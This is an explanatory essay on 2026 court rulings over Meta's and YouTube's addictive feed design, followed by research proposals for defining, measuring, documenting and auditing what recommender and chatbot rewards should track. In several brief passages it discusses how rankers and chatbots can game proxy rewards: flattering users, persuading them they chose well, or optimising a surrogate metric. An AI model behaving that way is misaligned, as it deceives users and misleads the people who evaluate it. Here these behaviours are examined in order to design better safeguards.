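In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because Section 230 of a 1996 US law shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The trial judge denied a new trial in June, and both companies have appealed.

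New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the state's case against Meta, in which a jury first considered claims of unfair practices and a judge then considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance. The jury decided that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, and it imposed $375 million in penalties. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports that in August the judge found Meta's platforms to be "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm.

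Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and their psychological harm to pollution. His order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and requires warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline. Meta has said it will appeal.

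The judge refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* quotes his reasoning that changes to autoplay and algorithmic recommendations had "clear Section 230 and First Amendment implications". Meta is therefore liable for the effects of its platforms' design, but its ranking can keep maximising the same things for up to three hours a day.

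These rulings decide legal responsibility and don't estimate how much of the harm a learned ranking policy caused. The Los Angeles verdict concerns one person, while the New Mexico judgment covers whole platforms, including messaging and contact between strangers. The science is also in dispute. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that experts reject the premise of the verdicts and that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as design defects.

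Several other claims remain allegations because no court ruled on them. A Florida teenager dropped his addiction case against Meta days before trial in July, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In October, plaintiffs in a case against Meta and Snap alleged that features such as endless scrolling had kept them hooked and harmed their mental health (CBS News, 2026, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*). At the end of that month, partway through a trial, Meta settled with a teenager who accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*).

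## Proposals for choosing and documenting what a reward should track

The judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay for harm but left open what its feeds should maximise instead. To settle that, someone has to name a value, choose a measure of it, check the measure, predict long-term results from early signals, weigh the value against other aims, and revise these choices as conditions change. Most proposals for doing this are based on argument and design practice, with few experiments to support them.

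### From a survey scale to a score

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) took one value, a healthy democracy, through the first few of these steps. As a measure, they used an existing survey scale of eight anti-democratic attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. Political scientists had used the scale to compare 25 treatments on 32,059 people. Jia and colleagues call a reward built from an established social-science measure a *societal objective function*.

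The survey measures people, but a ranker has to score posts, so the researchers rated how strongly each post would promote each attitude in its readers. For hostility towards the other party, a post got 1 point, plus 1 if it contained partisan name-calling and 1 if it contained emotion or exaggeration. The eight ratings add up to between 8 and 24. The researchers then turned the same rules into written instructions for GPT-4, a language model, which gave each post a rating and a reason.

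The researchers checked the score in stages. Two of them rated 405 political Facebook posts and agreed closely (0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This shows that the people who wrote the rules could apply them consistently, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans might read the posts differently. On 200 of the posts, GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals. On one attitude, support for undemocratic practices, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers no better than chance. It matched 72.5% of their ratings, whereas a rater who always answered 1 would have matched about 99%.

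GPT-4 may have applied the rule for that attitude more literally than the researchers did. A post gets a 2 if it only insults opponents or exaggerates, and a 3 if it insults opponents, exaggerates and supports undemocratic practices. The rule has no rating for a calm, polite post that urges a party to reject an election result.

Finally, Jia and colleagues tested whether the score changed readers' hostility towards the other party. They had 1,380 American partisans either read 60 political posts on a mock site or see no feed, and then rate their hostility from 0 to 100.

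| What participants saw | Hostility compared with a feed ranked by engagement |
|---|---|
| Posts with high anti-democratic scores moved down | −5.0 |
| Those posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | −4.5 |
| Those posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2, not significant |
| Equal attention to both parties' content | −1.0, not significant |
| Chronological feed | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

A second experiment, with 558 people, used GPT-4's ratings and found a similar reduction of 5.5 points. None of the feeds in the first experiment reduced support for undemocratic practices. The chronological feed did as well as the new ranking, and it does not require anyone to define democracy. Jia and colleagues reply that platforms want to keep control over ranking, and that their score lets platforms do so with less harm. The mock feed contained only politics, which makes up perhaps 2% of posts on Facebook,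 and participants answered the surveys right after a few minutes of reading. Piccardi and colleagues' field experiment, which used a similar list of eight warning signs, is better evidence of the effects of such a score in a real feed.

### Estimating slow outcomes from fast ones

Trust or well-being may take months to respond to a new ranker, and few companies will wait that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, know about the problem. A platform typically tests a change for a week and wants to predict its effect on daily users six months later.

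One method is a *surrogate index*, a formula that predicts the slow outcome from early measurements. The platform fits the formula to past users whose later outcomes it has recorded, then applies it to both groups in a new experiment. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains the two assumptions this requires. *Surrogacy* means that, once we know a user's early measurements, knowing their group doesn't improve the prediction. *Comparability* means that early measurements predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old data.

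Suppose past records show that each extra article a reader finishes per week is associated with 2 more points of satisfaction six months later (invented figures). A new ranker raises finished articles from 5 to 8 per week, so the index predicts a gain of 6 points. But the ranker does this by choosing shorter articles, from which readers learn less, and satisfaction falls by 1 point. Surrogacy fails because the ranker affects satisfaction in a way that the count of finished articles misses. The 2-point estimate may also have been too high from the start, if people with more free time both finish more articles and stay more satisfied.

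Optimising the index makes such errors more likely. A company that tests twenty rankers and launches the one with the highest predicted gain will tend to pick one whose gain the index overestimates. If the company then trains the next ranker on the index, the ranker can learn to produce short articles directly.

Early results usually agree with later ones. Across 200 Netflix experiments, the decision on whether to launch a change would have been the same at two weeks as at two months in 95% of cases. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the metric the company cares about. But they named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. Facebook removed several quality terms from some users' ranking, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less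 active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

These exceptions are a problem for rewards meant to track a societal value, because such rewards would often change the quality of content. Platforms also mostly predict commercial outcomes, such as daily users and revenue. To build a surrogate for polarization, a platform would need many long experiments that surveyed people about it, and few platforms have enough long experiments even for their own metrics. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a recommender that treats early signals as imperfect clues to a delayed reward instead of full substitutes for it. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

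### Setting the weight and keeping a record

Jia and colleagues' downranking feed sorted posts by the anti-democratic score alone, so it didn't need to weigh that score against engagement. A commercial ranker would probably subtract some multiple w of the score from predicted engagement. With invented figures, a hostile post with an engagement of 0.9 and a score of 16 would outrank a milder one with 0.7 and 9 only if w were below about 0.029. Designers can instead set a limit on the score and let training find the weight, as in the lending simulations, but someone still has to choose the limit.

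Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports in 2022 as a public record of such choices. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* sets out six parts:

| Part | Main questions |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when is this reward in use? |
| Optimisation intent | What is the goal, which metrics are in the reward, and which do overseers watch separately? |
| Institutional interface | Whom does the system affect, and how can they contest its decisions? |
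| Implementation | How did the designers build the reward, and which effects does their model leave out? |
| Evaluation | How did they test the system, and how well do the tests predict real use? |
| System maintenance | When is the next review, what would trigger an earlier one, and what has changed? |

Earlier documentation, such as model cards, describes a trained model at one point in time. A Reward Report has a changelog, so a reader can compare what the designers expected with what happened after launch and see why they changed the reward. It also lists *oversight metrics*, which designers monitor but exclude from the reward, along with their reasons for excluding them. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy and block launches over it amounts to adopting an oversight metric.

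The framework's creators worked with Meta's designers on a sample report for BlenderBot 3, a 2022 chatbot that learned from users' feedback. The report's questions include how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who could veto its operation. The creators also wrote samples for a film recommender, a traffic controller and a game-playing program, put a template online and organised a workshop. According to the project's website, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, many questions remain about where the framework applies.

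There is little sign that companies keep such reports on their main products. In *Deep RL Course documentation*, Lambert teaches the method and invites volunteers to write reports, because companies are largely unregulated and the burden falls on the public. Volunteers can describe a system's visible behaviour but rarely know its reward, though X is an exception because it has published its weights.

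### Who should choose the value

When the effects fall mainly on users, they have a good claim to choose what the reward tracks. They know their own goals and can change a setting they picked. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish *consented guidance*, where a user authorises a system to help with the user's own long-term goals, from *technocratic imposition*, where someone else defines those goals. A survey can also draw out more considered judgements than a click. But a user's settings may not take anyone else into account. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from users' own ratings contained fewer posts from the other political side.

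People who never open an app still live with its effects on elections or credit, which is a reason to let affected groups deliberate or vote on what its reward should track. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a bare ranking of preferences mixes values with addiction and social pressure, and makes moral disagreements look like differences of taste. Deliberation also brings out the reasons behind people's preferences. If one group puts free speech first because it helps people find the truth, and another puts moderation first to protect people's dignity, they can discuss those reasons. However, Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback takes years or decades, while the technology changes much faster. A majority may also choose a value that harms a minority.

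Companies make these choices already, whenever they set a weight. They hold the data, can run experiments, and can undo a mistake in days, as OpenAI did. Jia and colleagues add that every feed favours some values, so a company that states its values at least gives outsiders something to check. The problem is the company's incentives. In Edelman and colleagues' account, a person's wish for meaningful connection is measured as engagement in the recommender, as daily active users in the company's reports and as quarterly revenue in the market, and none of these measures connection itself.

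Gilbert and colleagues argue that choosing a reward often amounts to making public policy, and want regulators, standards bodies and courts to be able to examine and contest the choice. A regulator can also protect a careful company from losing business to a careless one. But a government that chose which values a feed should promote could use the same kind of score to rank its critics low, and American courts may not allow a government to make that choice. Both objections are much weaker against a rule that makes companies disclose what they maximise.

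Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many centres of oversight to a single one. This would limit the damage from any one bad choice, but it doesn't settle what to do when two centres disagree about the same feed. It would be reasonable to let users choose when the effects fall mostly on them, as with a chatbot's manner, and to give others a say over lending or political content.

### Training chatbots for well-being

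In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to chatbots. They argue that every provider should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it.

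Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but after weeks of hearing it the person may still be avoiding an honest look at the situation. They suggest three training signals that could detect this, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for each reply based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second is a model's prediction, from part of a conversation, of how things will turn out. The third comes from following users for days or weeks and favoring the conversations that led to less regret or more clarity.

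Critics could object that preferences are the right default, that long follow-up invades privacy, and that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues answer that the ordinary mode would remain, that follow-up would be voluntary and minimal, and that users would choose the alternative mode and could leave it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to check those too. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also treat flourishing as something each person or community defines, and would let people choose a system that simply follows instructions.

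Making the mode optional largely answers the objection that it is paternalistic, but the people who need it most may not choose it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, more than half picked the sycophantic one. The proposed signals have a deeper problem, because a chatbot rewarded for low regret can persuade people that they have decided well instead of helping them do so. Final reward, which left Alice content with her fast food, has the same weakness. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people surer that they were in the right, so this kind of persuasion looks easy to learn. Measures that don't depend on the user's judgement, such as whether someone reached a goal they set beforehand, would be harder to exploit.

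### Values that change after someone records them

A goal set beforehand can go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants keep a record of their values. In the model, changing conditions make some values work better than others, and people gradually adapt. The assistant pulls each person towards the recorded values, which lag behind the person's current ones. If conditions move steadily at speed v, the person ends up behind them by

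v × (α + λ) / (λw),

where w is how fast the person adapts alone, α how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ how fast it updates its record.

With the paper's usual settings of v = 0.002 and w = 0.05, a person with no pull from an assistant stays 0.04 behind. If α and λ are both 0.1, the lag doubles to 0.08. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag grows to 0.44. People with a strongly pulling assistant also take longer to recover after a sudden change in conditions. Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding the mismatch that would otherwise lead people to rely on the assistant less. If institutions follow public opinion, the lag slows them too.

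This is lock-in caused by an assistant that is faithful to its user. Values written by the developer carry a different risk, because in the model they make distinct subcultures more alike. Tomašev and colleagues propose *adaptive alignment*, in which the assistant pulls on its user less strongly and updates faster when the user falls behind changing conditions.

These results all come from equations and simulations, not observed users. The remedy also requires someone to measure which values suit current conditions, which again raises the question of who decides. The model counts any distance from those values as a loss, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting a social change can be morally necessary. An assistant that updated quickly would also adopt any changes it had caused. The safer lesson is probably to date every record of values and ask people again.

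### When the measure becomes the target

Any measured value becomes a new proxy once a system maximises it. A feed of only calm weather reports would do almost perfectly on Jia and colleagues' scale, because its posts would score at or near the minimum of 8, but democracies need political argument. The researchers warn that anger can be a fitting response to injustice, and that a feed should therefore balance several values.

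Using several measures helps if they have different flaws. A designer could pair the anti-democratic score with a test of what readers know about current events. Readers of the weather feed would do badly on that test. Measures that share a flaw help less. In Jia and colleagues' rules, name-calling and exaggeration count towards both partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, so a writer who avoids them can lower both scores without changing the message.

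Designers can also keep some measures out of training, as Reward Reports do with oversight metrics. Baldo and colleagues could see their counselling chatbot getting worse only because they graded its quality separately from its reward. But a company that repeatedly picks the version with the best held-out score is training on that score, though more slowly. The company would do better to use held-out measures to stop a launch than to choose between versions, and to replace those measures from time to time.

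Regular audits can detect when a measure drifts away from the value it is meant to track. Anderson and colleagues want providers to rerun the same well-being tests after every major update, and Reward Reports set both a date for the next review and events that trigger an earlier one. The timing of audits has to match how quickly the harm appears. An audit one month into Facebook's experiment would have supported removing the clickbait term. The company learned otherwise only because it was still comparing the two groups of users two years later.
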